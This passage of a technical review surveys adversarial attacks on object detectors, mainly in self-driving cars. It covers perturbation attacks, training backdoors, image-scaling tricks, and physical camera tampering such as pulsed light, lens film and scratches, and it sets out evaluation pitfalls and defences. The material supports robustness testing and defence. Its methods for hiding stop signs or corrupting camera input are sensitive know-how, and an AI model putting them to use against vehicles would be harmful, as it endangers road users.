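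*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) uses a similar loss to shift the centres of proposals and distort their shapes. The loss multiplies each proposal's box term by the proposal's confidence, so the attack concentrates on the boxes most likely to survive filtering.

Chow and colleagues compared the three attacks on a Faster R-CNN that scored 67.37 mAP on clean images from PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 object classes:

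| Attack | Loss terms | mAP after attack | Largest pixel change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | All three | 2.64 | 0.031 | 1.68 |
| DAG | L_class | 3.56 | 0.024 | 7.99 |
| RAP | L_obj and L_box | 4.78 | 0.082 | 4.04 |

They call TOG the most powerful of the attacks because it leaves the lowest mAP. It is also faster than DAG and RAP. But DAG's mAP was within a point of TOG's, and DAG changed the image less. It changed pixels by about 6 brightness levels, against 8 for TOG, and altered about half of them, where TOG altered nearly all. RAP changed some pixels by as much as 21 levels. Because the attacks had no common limit on how much they could change the image, their ranking depends on what the tester values.

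Researchers also categorize these attacks inconsistently. Chow and colleagues list DAG as untargeted because its false labels are random, but Nguyen and colleagues list it as targeted, presumably because each proposal gets a particular false label. A tester who reads only the category name could easily misunderstand the attack's goal.

### Planting failures during training

An attacker with access to training can build the same failures into a detector. In a backdoor attack, the detector works normally until a trigger appears, such as a blue square on a road sign. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) trains detectors to miss any object that carries the trigger, or to give it a label of the attacker's choice. Earlier backdoors reviewed in the paper could also make the detector report nonexistent objects or overload it.

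Their method adds a penalty to the training loss for each predicted box that overlaps a triggered object:

penalty = −ln(1 − σ(z − τ))

Here z is the raw score for the object's true class, σ is the sigmoid and τ is a cut-off. The penalty is 0.007 when z is five units below the cut-off and 5.007 when it is five units above. Training therefore lowers the true class's score whenever the trigger is present. The detector learns to predict a false class if the training labels supply one, and to treat the object as background if they don't.

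This attacker must control the training code, a stronger assumption than being able to slip altered images into a dataset. Dunnett and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that companies often outsource training or start from weights someone else trained. They also found that altering only the data gave uneven results. UBA, a data-poisoning attack, made 97.9 percent of triggered objects vanish from the output of DINO, a relative of DETR, but only 28.7 percent from that of FCOS, a one-stage detector. BadDet+ reached about 97 percent or more on DINO, FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

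The BadDet+ backdoor lowered DINO's mAP on clean COCO images from 50.4 to 44.4, a drop that a buyer might notice, while FCOS and Faster R-CNN lost about a point each. The attack was also less effective with physical triggers. On traffic signs, these hid 60 to 85 percent of objects, depending on the detector, compared with 93 to 98 percent for digitally added triggers in fixed positions. For making YOLOv5 assign wrong labels, poisoning the data alone worked better than BadDet+.

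### Counting successes

mAP combines all kinds of error in one number, so Chow and colleagues also define a success rate for each goal. They compare the detector's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean one:

- Missed objects: the share of clean detections that no box overlaps sufficiently after the attack.
- Invented objects: the share of images in which the detector returns more boxes than before.
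- Wrong labels: the share of clean detections that a box with the attacker's chosen label overlaps sufficiently after the attack.

In the frame with six boxes, an attack might remove the stop sign's box, move the real person's box until it barely overlaps its old position, relabel the nearer car "truck", and add a false car in an empty lane. The rate for missed objects is 2/6, or 33 percent, because the stop sign's box is gone and the person's moved box counts as missing. If the attacker wanted every object to become a truck, the rate for wrong labels is 1/6, or 17 percent. The attack fails the test for invented objects because there are still six boxes, even though the detector now reports an obstacle ahead that does not exist.

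The frame also shows a drawback of using the clean detections as the reference. One of the six boxes is the false "person" on the postbox, so an attack that removed it would count as a success even though it made the detections more accurate.

The rate for wrong labels also doesn't measure whether the detector still reports the true label. A detector can return two boxes for one stop sign, one labelled "stop sign" and one "umbrella", and software that acts on any stop sign would still stop the car. Dunnett and colleagues found that backdoored detectors often do this. An earlier backdoor, BadDet, made FCOS report the attacker's label for 99.5 percent of triggered objects, but the detector still reported the true label for 75.9 percent. Dunnett and colleagues propose also publishing this second figure, which they call the "true detection rate". For BadDet+ on the same detector, the two figures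 were 99.3 and 2.8 percent.

Researchers also disagree on what it means for an object to vanish. Dunnett and colleagues say an object has vanished if no sufficiently overlapping box has its original class, so a stop sign relabelled "umbrella" would count. It would not count for Chow and colleagues, who treat an object as still detected if it has a box of any class. Their stricter rule suits an obstacle that a car must avoid whatever it is, but for a stop sign, a wrong label may be as bad as a missing box.

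Success can also be defined by the product's confidence threshold. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Phuc, Vuong and colleagues count a detection as defeated when its class confidence falls below that threshold. Their attack increases the detector's full loss and changes only pixels inside the boxes the detector currently predicts. They plot success against the distortion of the image. On YOLOv8, more than 80 percent of attacks succeeded at a distortion of 10 percent, and further distortion added little. A curve like this is more informative than a single success rate. But they define distortion as one minus the correlation between the original and attacked images, so 10 percent on this scale has no simple equivalent in brightness levels.

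### When average precision hides an attack

In TOG's best-known result, the version designed to cause any kind of error lowered YOLOv3's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 83.43 to 0.56 at a budget of 0.031. The result is now dated, since YOLOv3 came out in 2018 and Chow and colleagues published the attack in 2020, but it showed that changes most viewers would miss could make a popular detector useless.

mAP is a poor guide to the kind of failure. The same detector scored 0.32 mAP under the version of the attack that hides every object and 0.25 under the version that invents objects, which is almost identical. The number of boxes easily distinguishes the two. Chow and colleagues plotted this number against the confidence threshold and found far fewer boxes than normal after the first attack, far more after the second, and about the usual number after an attack on the labels.

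In the frame from the car, AP for "person" stayed at 1 despite the false box on the postbox. Even many false boxes can leave AP unchanged. Suppose an image contains two cars and the detector finds both, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. An attack then adds 100 false "car" boxes at 0.3. As the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.8, recall rises from 0.5 to 1 and precision stays at 1. At 0.3, precision falls to 2/102, or about 0.02, but recall cannot rise any further, so this last step adds nothing to the area under the curve and AP is still 1. A product with a threshold of 0.25 would report 102 cars, 100 of them false.

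The same 100 boxes give very different scores at other confidences:

| Confidence of the 100 false boxes | AP | Phantom cars at a threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.85 | 0.51 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 100 |

AP depends on how the boxes rank, so false boxes lower it only if they rank above real ones. TOG's invented objects lower mAP because the detector gives them high confidence. Over a whole test set, false boxes with lower confidence can also reduce AP, because the evaluator ranks the boxes from all images together, and false boxes at 0.3 would outrank real cars at 0.2 in other images. An attacker who wants to confuse or slow a product, however, only needs false boxes that score above the product's confidence threshold.

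Conversely, a low mAP does not prove that objects have vanished. With triggers on the objects, UBA lowered FCOS to 4.89 mAP, but only 28.7 percent of the objects had vanished, as shown earlier. Dunnett and colleagues found that many duplicate and phantom boxes near the real objects had pulled the score down.

### A replication with a much weaker result

Chow and colleagues used TOG to lower YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 54.16 to 3.52. Nguyen and colleagues later wrote their own version of TOG, which lowered it only from 52.8 to 21.7, even though it also took ten steps and had a slightly larger perturbation budget (10/255 instead of about 8/255).

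A difference in scoring is an unlikely explanation. Nguyen and colleagues define mAP as an average over several IoU requirements, but their clean score of 58.1 for Faster R-CNN looks like a score at an IoU of 0.5 alone. Dunnett and colleagues report only 37.0 for a Faster R-CNN on COCO with that kind of averaging. A score at 0.5 alone would make the 58.1 comparable with the score in the original paper.

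The software is a more likely cause. Nguyen and colleagues moved the attack from the TensorFlow programming framework to PyTorch. They worked from the published description and warn that their results may differ for this reason. Published descriptions are often incomplete or inaccurate. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022), which deals with models that label every pixel, gives the example of DAG. According to the original paper, this attack continues until every target has a wrong label, but the released code stops at 99 percent.

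The detectors also differed, as the re-implementation used weights from MMDetection, a widely used collection of detectors. An attack may still affect two models differently even if they have the same design and similar clean scores. Input size could also matter. The original YOLOv3 took images of 416 by 416 pixels, and Chow and colleagues found that resizing an attacked image restores some of the mAP. Step size could be another factor, since Nguyen and colleagues give the budget and the number of steps but not the step size.

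The gap also appears for other attack goals, so it is not peculiar to one loss. Hiding objects left YOLOv3 with 0.41 mAP in the original and 32.1 in the re-implementation. For inventing objects, the figures were 1.46 and 38.3. In the re-implementation, a single step towards hiding objects lowered mAP to 39.9, and nine more steps lowered it only to 32.1. An attacker who can see every gradient should normally gain more than that from extra steps. This points to a problem with the optimization but does not identify it.

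Running the original code on the MMDetection weights, and the new code on the original weights, would distinguish between the two main explanations. Without those tests, 3.52 is the safer guide to what a white-box attacker could do to YOLOv3.

The percentages in the A\*STAR study also need checking. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the drop as 1 minus the attacked mAP divided by the clean mAP. Three of the drops they print for ten-step attacks do not match their own mAP figures. (DPAttack, in the second row, uses a visible patch.)

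| Detector and attack | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Printed drop | Recomputed drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, TOG for any error | 52.8 | 21.7 | 60.22% | 58.9% |
| YOLOv3, DPAttack | 52.8 | 45.0 | 22.68% | 14.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, TOG for invented objects | 58.1 | 45.0 | 14.77% | 22.5% |

The last error probably comes from dividing by the wrong clean score, because a fall from YOLOv3's 52.8 to 45.0 is a drop of 14.77 percent. In the first row, the misprint may be in the mAP, since a value of 21.0 would give the printed drop. None of this closes the gap with the original TOG result, but it changes some comparisons. On Faster R-CNN, where DPAttack caused a drop of 20 percent, TOG's invented objects do less damage than DPAttack by the printed figures but more by the recomputed ones.

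### What a test report must state

Someone reading a test report should be able to repeat the attack and work out what it would do to a particular product. For that, the report has to give:

- The goal, and the exact rule for counting a success.
- The budget, including the size and number of steps. DPatch, a patch attack designed for thousands of steps, lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 6.4 percent when Nguyen and colleagues allowed it ten.
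- The attacker's knowledge, both while preparing the attack and while using it. Chow and colleagues describe one perturbation that works on any image as a black-box attack, because adding it to a new image takes about a millisecond and needs no access to the detector. Preparing it took eight hours of training against that same detector.
- The input resolution, and whether the software pads, crops or stretches the image.
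- The confidence and overlap thresholds. A phantom box at 0.5 would pass YOLO26's default confidence threshold of 0.25, but not the 0.70 that Chow and colleagues give as the default for Faster R-CNN.
- The maximum number of boxes. If a product kept only the top 100, the 100 false cars at 0.95 would push both real cars off the list.
- The hardware, with times for the detector and the attack. On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Super, TOG needed about a second per image and YOLOv3 about 0.03 seconds, so an attacker with that card could not compute a new perturbation for every frame of live video.
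- The result of an attack adapted to the defence. If a product rejects combinations of objects that rarely occur together, the tester should choose false labels that fit the scene, as two of the attacks surveyed by Nguyen and colleagues do.

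## Checking the camera and the resizing step

A test report has to give the input resolution because a detector rarely works on the picture the camera took. Software resizes the frame first, so a person who checks the full-size picture may see something quite different from what the network receives. An attacker can create that difference on purpose, or interfere earlier with the light, the lens or the sensor.

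### How a picture can change when it shrinks

Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest way to shrink an image, copies one input pixel for each output pixel and ignores the rest. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 4 × 4 image reduced to 2 × 2, where the algorithm reads only 4 of the 16 input pixels. An attacker can store one picture in those 4 and use the other 12 to show a person something else. When an image is reduced to a third of its width and height, the algorithm reads only one pixel in nine.

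Xiao and colleagues made two images of 224 by 672 pixels that looked like sheep and gave them to GoogLeNet, which takes inputs of 224 by 224. After resizing, one image showed a wolf and the other a cat, and the classifier labeled them "white wolf" and "lynx cat". The original images were larger than the input in only one dimension, so about a third of their pixels carried the hidden picture.

A more refined attack starts with an ordinary image S and a target image T of the network's input size, then looks for the smallest change Δ that turns one into the other during scaling. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, write this as

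minimize ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

with all brightness values kept between 0 and 255. The attacker must meet two conditions: the altered image has to match T after resizing, and at full size it has to be indistinguishable from S. The fewer pixels the algorithm reads, the easier it is to do both.

The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the network's input size, but not the network's weights. Common software libraries offer only a few scaling options, and Quiring and colleagues note that an attacker can also work out the settings by sending test images. Making the network more robust would not help, because the resized picture shows a wolf, and even a classifier that resisted every small perturbation would label it "wolf".

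### Which cameras are exposed

These attacks work because scaling algorithms use some pixels much more than others. Five of the six framework and library combinations that Xiao and colleagues list use bilinear scaling by default. This method takes a weighted average of the four input pixels closest to each sampling point. The number of pixels it skips depends on the reduction factor, as the table shows for a network input 640 pixels wide. The figures apply when the software lines up pixel centres in the usual way and does not smooth the image first.

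| Camera frame | Reduction factor | Pixels that bilinear scaling uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1280 × 720 | 2 | 4 of every 4 |
| 1920 × 1080 | 3 | 1 of every 9 |
| 2560 × 1440 | 4 | 4 of every 16 |
| 3840 × 2160 | 6 | 4 of every 36 |

At a factor of 2, the sampling point lies midway between four pixels, which all count equally, so there are no ignored pixels for an attacker to exploit. At a factor of 3, it falls exactly on one pixel and the other eight have no influence. Quiring and colleagues likewise note that scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow can amount to nearest-neighbour at odd whole-number factors.

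The 1280 by 720 frames from the camera behind the windscreen are therefore safe from this attack by luck. If the manufacturer replaced the camera with a 1920 by 1080 model and kept the same software, the new frames would be vulnerable. The stop sign would cover 78 by 78 pixels, and only 676 of those 6,084 pixels would reach the network. An attacker with access to the image file could overwrite those 676 with background colours and leave the other 5,408 unchanged. A person would still see a sign, though it might look speckled.

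Some systems shrink images much more. Xiao and colleagues cite Nvidia's sample self-driving models of the time, which took inputs of 200 by 66 pixels, while the recommended cameras mostly produced images of 1928 by 1208. Shrinking those images to the input size with nearest-neighbour scaling would use about one pixel in 176.

### Using every pixel

Area scaling removes the cause by averaging all the input pixels that fall within each output pixel. Antialiased scaling works similarly, with a filter that widens as the image is shrunk further. Suppose an attacker wants to darken an output pixel from 120 to 30 after a threefold reduction. Changing one input pixel is enough with nearest-neighbour scaling, but with area scaling, turning one of the nine pixels black lowers the average by only about 13. To reach 30, the attacker has to darken the nine pixels by an average of 90 levels, which would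 be easy to notice.

Xiao and colleagues suggest bicubic scaling as a more robust option. At most reduction factors, it draws on 16 pixels instead of 4. But at a factor of exactly 3, without antialiasing, the standard formula gives the central pixel full weight and its neighbours none, so bicubic scaling is no better than nearest-neighbour.

Quiring and colleagues report that area scaling is slower than the vulnerable algorithms but don't say by how much, and they suggest that a real-time system might prefer a one-off check for attacks. A developer would have to time both methods on the product's own hardware. Developers can also repair the image before scaling by replacing the pixels the algorithm will read with values reconstructed from their neighbours. A product with a fixed camera can reject images of any size other than the camera's, although that won't stop an attacker who alters images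 of the right size.

Checking for attacks is useful when a company wants to know whether someone has tampered with a collection of images. Because the altered pixels lie at regular intervals, they produce peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum. Quiring and colleagues' frequency checks found every attack that replaced the whole picture and 90 percent of those that changed a small area. Their other methods, which compare pixel values directly, caught at least three in four of the small changes. When the attacker adapted to the checks, the frequency methods failed but the pixel comparisons still worked, so Quiring and colleagues recommend using both. In a moving car, though, prevention seems the better choice, because detecting an attack doesn't restore a stop sign that is missing from the image.

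### Getting the altered image into the system

These experiments used classifiers. The mechanism does not depend on the model, so a detector whose software skips pixels when resizing should be just as vulnerable. But they didn't measure how often a hidden change would survive a detector's own preprocessing or produce the boxes the attacker wants.

The attacker's harder problem is getting the chosen pixels to the resizing step. A service that accepts uploaded photographs receives those exact pixels, but a camera doesn't. With a printed sign, particular points on the sign would have to land on particular pixels while the car moved and the lens blurred them together. Xiao and colleagues call an attack through a real camera "challenging but not impossible", which may understate the difficulty for a moving vehicle. They also consider an attacker who has taken over the sensor. This attacker could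 send any picture, but with a scaling attack, a person watching the full-size video would see nothing wrong.

Attacking through the training data is more practical. Quiring and Rieck (*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, 2020) hid a backdoor trigger, a black square in one corner, so that it appeared only after software reduced the images from 256 by 256 pixels to 32 by 32. Altering 5 percent of the training images made the backdoor work almost every time. Hiding the square did not lower the success rate, but it left some odd noise in the corner that a quick inspection could easily miss.

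Quiring and Rieck note that an attacker could hide a trigger in training photographs this way and later display it openly on a road sign. This would suit the detector backdoors described earlier, where a coloured square stops the detector from reporting the sign. Their experiment used a small classifier and tiny images, so the 5 percent figure may not hold for a detector. A company that buys training images can reduce the risk cheaply by having people inspect them at the size the network receives.

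### When resizing weakens an attack

Resizing can also weaken an attack. Chow and colleagues computed perturbations for YOLOv3 at an input size of 416 by 416 pixels, and these lowered its mAP from 83.43 to 0.56. When they resized the attacked images to 352 by 352, its mAP rose to 25.26.

Resizing probably weakens a perturbation in two ways. A perturbation often raises the value of one pixel and lowers the next, so much of the change cancels if resizing blends the two. Resizing also changes how the detector's grids line up with the picture. YOLOv3's coarsest cells are 32 pixels wide, so 13 of them span an image 416 pixels wide, but only 11 span one 352 pixels wide. A pattern tuned to mislead the candidates in one set of cells may not mislead those in another.

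Input size varies more among detectors than among classifiers. A classifier such as VGG19 or ResNet usually takes 224 by 224 pixels. Users of a detector often choose the size, using a larger input to find distant objects or a smaller one for speed. With minimal padding, the shape of the input also depends on the camera. An attacker who has the exact weights may therefore still not know the input size. This also hinders scaling attacks, since an image built to change when resized to 640 pixels may not change when resized to 352.

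This is a weak defence on its own. A score of 25.26 is still 58 points below the clean result, and attackers can prepare for several sizes at once. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023) describes expectation over transformation, in which the attacker optimizes a pattern over many images taken from different distances and angles. The attacker could easily add different input sizes to that set. The resulting pattern would probably have to be stronger or more visible, as Lu and colleagues found when they wanted one to keep working while a camera approached a stop sign.

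Padding also restricts the attacker, because a sticker or a lamp in the scene cannot change the grey rows it adds. A test that lets the perturbation cover those rows may overstate the danger. Someone who uploads a file can't change the padding either, but can avoid it by uploading a square picture.

### Pulsed light and cameras that combine exposures

Many cameras build each frame from several exposures, using a short one for the bright parts of a scene and a long one for the dark parts. This technique, called high dynamic range (HDR), relies on the lighting staying the same across the exposures. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) disrupts HDR with a flashlight that pulses 120 times a second.

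Some sensors use exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. If a light pulses every 8.3 milliseconds, the longest exposure catches about six pulses, the middle one catches one at most, and the shortest usually catches none. The exposures then give inconsistent measurements of the scene's brightness. Depending on how the camera merges them, the frame can come out too dark, too bright or low in contrast. The attacker doesn't have to synchronize the light with the camera or know how it merges exposures.

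Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors, with a 2-watt light two metres away. Pulsing the light made half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera at least 80 percent darker than under steady light of the same measured strength. It also made the Wyze camera switch on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials, which never happened under steady or randomly flashing light. Other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures.

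The darkening is measured against steady light, which makes it look larger than a comparison with an ordinary night scene would. On the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the pulses, so the attacked picture was only about a fifth darker than the one with no light. A camera running without HDR also lost at least half its brightness in 27 to 30 percent of frames, so turning HDR off would not remove the problem.

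Domeke and colleagues also tried the attack on a parked car fitted with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software OpenPilot. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23 percent of frames. The device's screen displayed neither the green planned path nor the red blocked-path warning that appeared in the control trials. They did not look inside OpenPilot, so the experiment does not show that a detector missed the cone.

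In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8 percent even at close range. At night, from four metres, the loss of brightness grew from 15 percent with a 2-watt source to 80 percent with a 20-watt one. Domeke and colleagues propose discarding any exposure that disagrees with the others before merging them. In night scenes that they processed with their own HDR software, this caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and reduced the typical brightness error from 60 to 13 percent. Camera makers would have to build this check into their own processing, which product developers often can't change.

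### Stripes, vibration and radio interference

Most small cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row. A light that flickers too fast for people to notice can be on for some rows and off for others, leaving stripes in the picture. If a camera took 20 milliseconds to read 720 rows, an LED flickering 1,000 times a second would produce a pair of light and dark bands every 36 rows, so one or two pairs would fit on the 52-pixel stop sign.

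In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used this effect to make a traffic sign recognition system misclassify signs in up to 94 percent of frames as a vehicle passed. They had to keep the stripes steady from frame to frame, because a single wrong label would probably not matter. According to *New Attack Against Self-Driving Car AI* (2024), in one version the attacker follows the vehicle with a tracker and needs no access to the vehicle, but cannot choose which wrong sign the system reports. To choose the sign, the attacker needs a device on the camera's power wire, which someone might attach during maintenance.

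*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) reviews an earlier LED attack that succeeded up to 99 percent of the time, but only with white-box access to the model. Attacks can also use infrared light, which some car cameras detect but people can't see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an attack that puts an infrared display on the traffic sign, which the attacker can switch on and reprogram. All 12 models it tests are sign classifiers.

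Sound can disturb the motion sensors that cameras use for image stabilization. The camera then corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the picture. The 2026 paper on facial recognition describes this as a black-box attack, so the attacker doesn't need the model's weights. The 2023 survey describes a related attack, AMPLE, that blurs the image by rotating and vibrating the camera and can make the detector miss a car or report one that isn't there. Rough roads and rain also blur frames without any attacker.

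Radio-frequency interference reaches the sensor's electronics directly. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) explains that this interference changes pixel values and can mislead object detection, image classification, face recognition and depth estimation. Researchers have tried both targeted and untargeted attacks of this kind against classifiers and detectors. The paper reports that no effective defence is available yet and therefore proposes a way to recognize the interference without extra hardware.

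### Tape, patches and scratches on the lens

An attacker who can briefly touch the camera has more options. Laskov's *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (2026) describes the Perspective-Shift attack, which a group from Munich presented in August 2026. The attacker puts a particular kind of tape over a car's camera or its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026), which probably refers to the same research, reports that an inconspicuous film on the sensors can cause serious accidents. Neither source gives a success rate. Laskov points out that both sensors are on the outside of the car and few drivers ever check them.

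*The Translucent Patch* uses coloured film on the lens. In a first trial on a Tesla, a red patch made the driver-assistance system misread a stop sign, and a cyan patch made it interpret a red traffic light as green. The main experiments used object detectors and also measured the effect on classes the attacker wanted to leave alone. Because a patch on the lens affects every frame, hiding one kind of object requires a patch that works on every instance, wherever it appears, which is harder than making a sticker for one stop sign. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) also targets object detection, but replaces the fixed film with a transparent display so that the attacker can change the pattern.

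An attacker may only need to scratch the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes small scratches designed to turn headlights and other compact lights into streaks, which mislead software that estimates distance from a single camera. In physical tests, the errors in estimated distance were well beyond normal fluctuation, and the scratches also affected detectors that place boxes in three dimensions. A scratch has no effect until a suitable light comes into view, and a mechanic would have little reason to think it was deliberate.

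The table compares the access each attack needs with the kind of system that researchers tested.

| Attack | Access needed | Tested system | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsed light on HDR | Line of sight, a few metres, darkness | Cameras and a parked OpenPilot car | Dark, bright or low-contrast frames |
| LED stripes | Lamp near the sign, plus the camera's power wire to choose the label | Traffic sign recognition | Wrong class in up to 94% of frames |
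| Infrared display | The sign | 12 sign classifiers | Wrong class |
| Vibration (AMPLE) | Ability to make the camera move or vibrate | Vehicle detection | Cars vanish or appear |
| Radio interference | A transmitter within range of the sensor | Classifiers and detectors | Altered pixels, wrong outputs |
| Coloured film | The lens | Detectors and a Tesla | Misread stop sign and traffic light |
| Scratch | The lens, once | Depth estimation and 3D detectors | Shifted distance estimates |

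These results are hard to rank because a wrong sign class, a dark frame and a distance error aren't measured on the same scale. Tests with a parked car or a single sign on a test road also leave out traffic, weather and the other sensors a vehicle might use to detect the error.

### Which of these risks come from detection

Most of these attacks apply to any vision model. A classifier is as vulnerable as a detector to a scaling routine that skips pixels, and darkness, stripes and radio interference damage the picture whatever model receives it. An assessor choosing between a classifier and a detector therefore has little reason to count these attacks against the detector. Area scaling and a check on the exposures would help both kinds of model.

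Detection adds risk where an attack changes something that a classifier doesn't report. If a film on the lens shifted the whole scene ten pixels horizontally and vertically, a classifier would probably give the same label. A detector would also keep a stop sign's label and confidence, but a shift of that size is enough for an evaluator to count the sign as missed. In a detector that also estimates distance, a scratch can put a car in the wrong place without changing its label. Film on the lens can also hide one class and leave the others detectable, so the camera appears to be working normally.

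A very dark frame is a problem for both classifiers and detectors, but it's easier to overlook with a detector. A classifier still returns a label, possibly with a low score that alerts someone. A detector returns an empty list, just as it would for an empty road. Software that relies on that list needs a separate check of brightness and contrast to determine whether the camera could have shown an object.

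## Testing the network: is a detector harder to fool than a classifier?

Classifiers and detectors differ more in the network than in the camera and resizing steps before it. Many researchers believe that detectors are much harder to fool. Their argument is good, but it relies on an assumption that attackers can violate.

### Why suppressing one candidate is not enough

In the example frame, 20 candidate boxes on the nearer car pass the confidence threshold, and NMS keeps the best one. If an attack pushes that box below the threshold, NMS keeps the next best and the car is still detected. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason detectors are hard to fool. To erase an object, an attack has to push every candidate that overlaps it below the threshold. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about Faster R-CNN,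 where several region proposals of different sizes and shapes can cover one object. A classifier makes a single prediction for the whole image, so an attack has only that prediction to change.

Suppose an attack has a 90 percent chance of suppressing each candidate, and the candidates are independent. The chance that all 20 are suppressed is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, so the detector finds the car 88 percent of the time. To hide the car 95 percent of the time, the attacker would need a 99.7 percent chance of suppressing each candidate. The stop sign has only five candidates, so the detector would find it 41 percent of the time. Small and distant objects therefore get less protection than large ones, because they have fewer candidates.

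But the candidates aren't independent. The same backbone computes them from the same pixels, and neighbouring cells share most of their features. A perturbation that stops those features from responding to a car lowers all 20 scores together. If the candidates always succeeded or failed together, the detector would find the car only 10 percent of the time, the same as with a single candidate. A real detector should find it between 10 and 88 percent of the time.

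Attackers also optimise against the whole group. Eykholt and colleagues minimise the highest "stop sign" probability among all the boxes, so each step works on whichever candidate is currently strongest. Wu and colleagues add up a penalty over all candidates:

L = Σᵢ max(sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Here sᵢ is the raw score of candidate i, which is positive if the detector finds an object there. A score of 3 adds 16 to the loss, a score of 0 adds 1, and a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. The optimisation therefore acts mostly on confident candidates and not at all on those already suppressed. Wu and colleagues mapped YOLOv2's scores and found that a patch on a person lowered them at all the positions corresponding to that person.

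The near-zero mAP that TOG achieved on YOLOv3 fits this explanation. If the candidates were independent, an attack would have to be almost perfect on each one to get that result. Attacking with a physical object is harder because, as the camera moves, the object lands in different grid cells at different sizes, and the pattern has to work in all of them. Eykholt and colleagues found that their early patterns failed once the sign moved from its original position in the image.

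### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

In 2017, a group that included Ivan Evtimov and Kevin Eykholt altered stop signs with posters and stickers so that road-sign classifiers misclassified them from many distances and angles. The group cropped the sign out of each photograph and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels before giving it to the classifier. In a car, a detector has to find the sign first, so the danger depended on whether such signs could also fool a detector.

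In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that printed adversarial examples probably could not fool a detector. They photographed stop signs from a car, computed perturbations against a YOLO detector, printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The changes were large, up to 51 brightness levels for the one-step attack.

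| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Many-step attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, an attack that searches for small changes | 34% | 33% |

Lu and colleagues were more confident than their data justify when they concluded that distance destroys the perturbation and that a car would read most frames correctly. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72 percent of the unaltered signs, so the attacks had few detections to prevent. At half a metre the many-step attack more than halved the detection rate. The team also made each pattern from a single image and did not try to make it work at several distances.

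One of Lu and colleagues' results even suggests the opposite. They also computed patterns against a road-sign classifier and tested the prints on YOLO. With the one-step attack, the detection rate fell from 67 to 47 percent at half a metre, but from 30 to 7 percent at 1.5 metres. They attribute this to the patterns being coarser, so a camera can still pick them up from further away.

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the other group's photographs and videos of altered stop signs. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* gives no frame counts because Lu and colleagues considered the effect too strong to need statistics.

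They gave several reasons for the difference. The classifier's images are cropped closely and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are never exact, so the pattern reaches the labelling step at varying offsets and scales. A 32 by 32 crop has few pixels to alter, whereas each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels. The detector can also use the surroundings, which cropping removes.

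These tests are good evidence that an attack on a classifier does not automatically work on a detector. They are weak evidence of how well detectors resist attacks designed for them, because the makers of those signs had not targeted a detector. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and claimed only that no one had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector.

By December they had made one. Lu and colleagues took 60 frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs, and searched for a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's highest "stop sign" score in each frame, on average. When they inserted three such patterns into videos digitally, the detector found the sign in only 12 of 260 frames. The printed versions did much worse:

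| Pattern | Frames in which the detector found the printed sign | Frames in which it found a real sign nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Large change | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Large change, kept closer to a normal sign | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Extreme change | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

The real signs were smaller than the printed ones and so probably harder to detect, which means the comparison may understate the attack's effect. Even so, only the extreme pattern clearly made a difference. Patterns confined to part of a sign occasionally hid a distant sign in digital tests but never worked reliably. Lu and colleagues suggested that a detector's box prediction "acts as a form of natural defense".

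### Physical signs that worked

In 2018, two groups reported physical signs that fooled detectors much better. Chen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN with ShapeShifter. At each step, they pasted the sign onto a background photograph at a random size, position and rotation, and ran the region proposal network. They then adjusted the pattern to favour a false label on average across the proposals that the network's filter kept. The filter provides no usable gradient, so they treated its selection as fixed within each step. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters.

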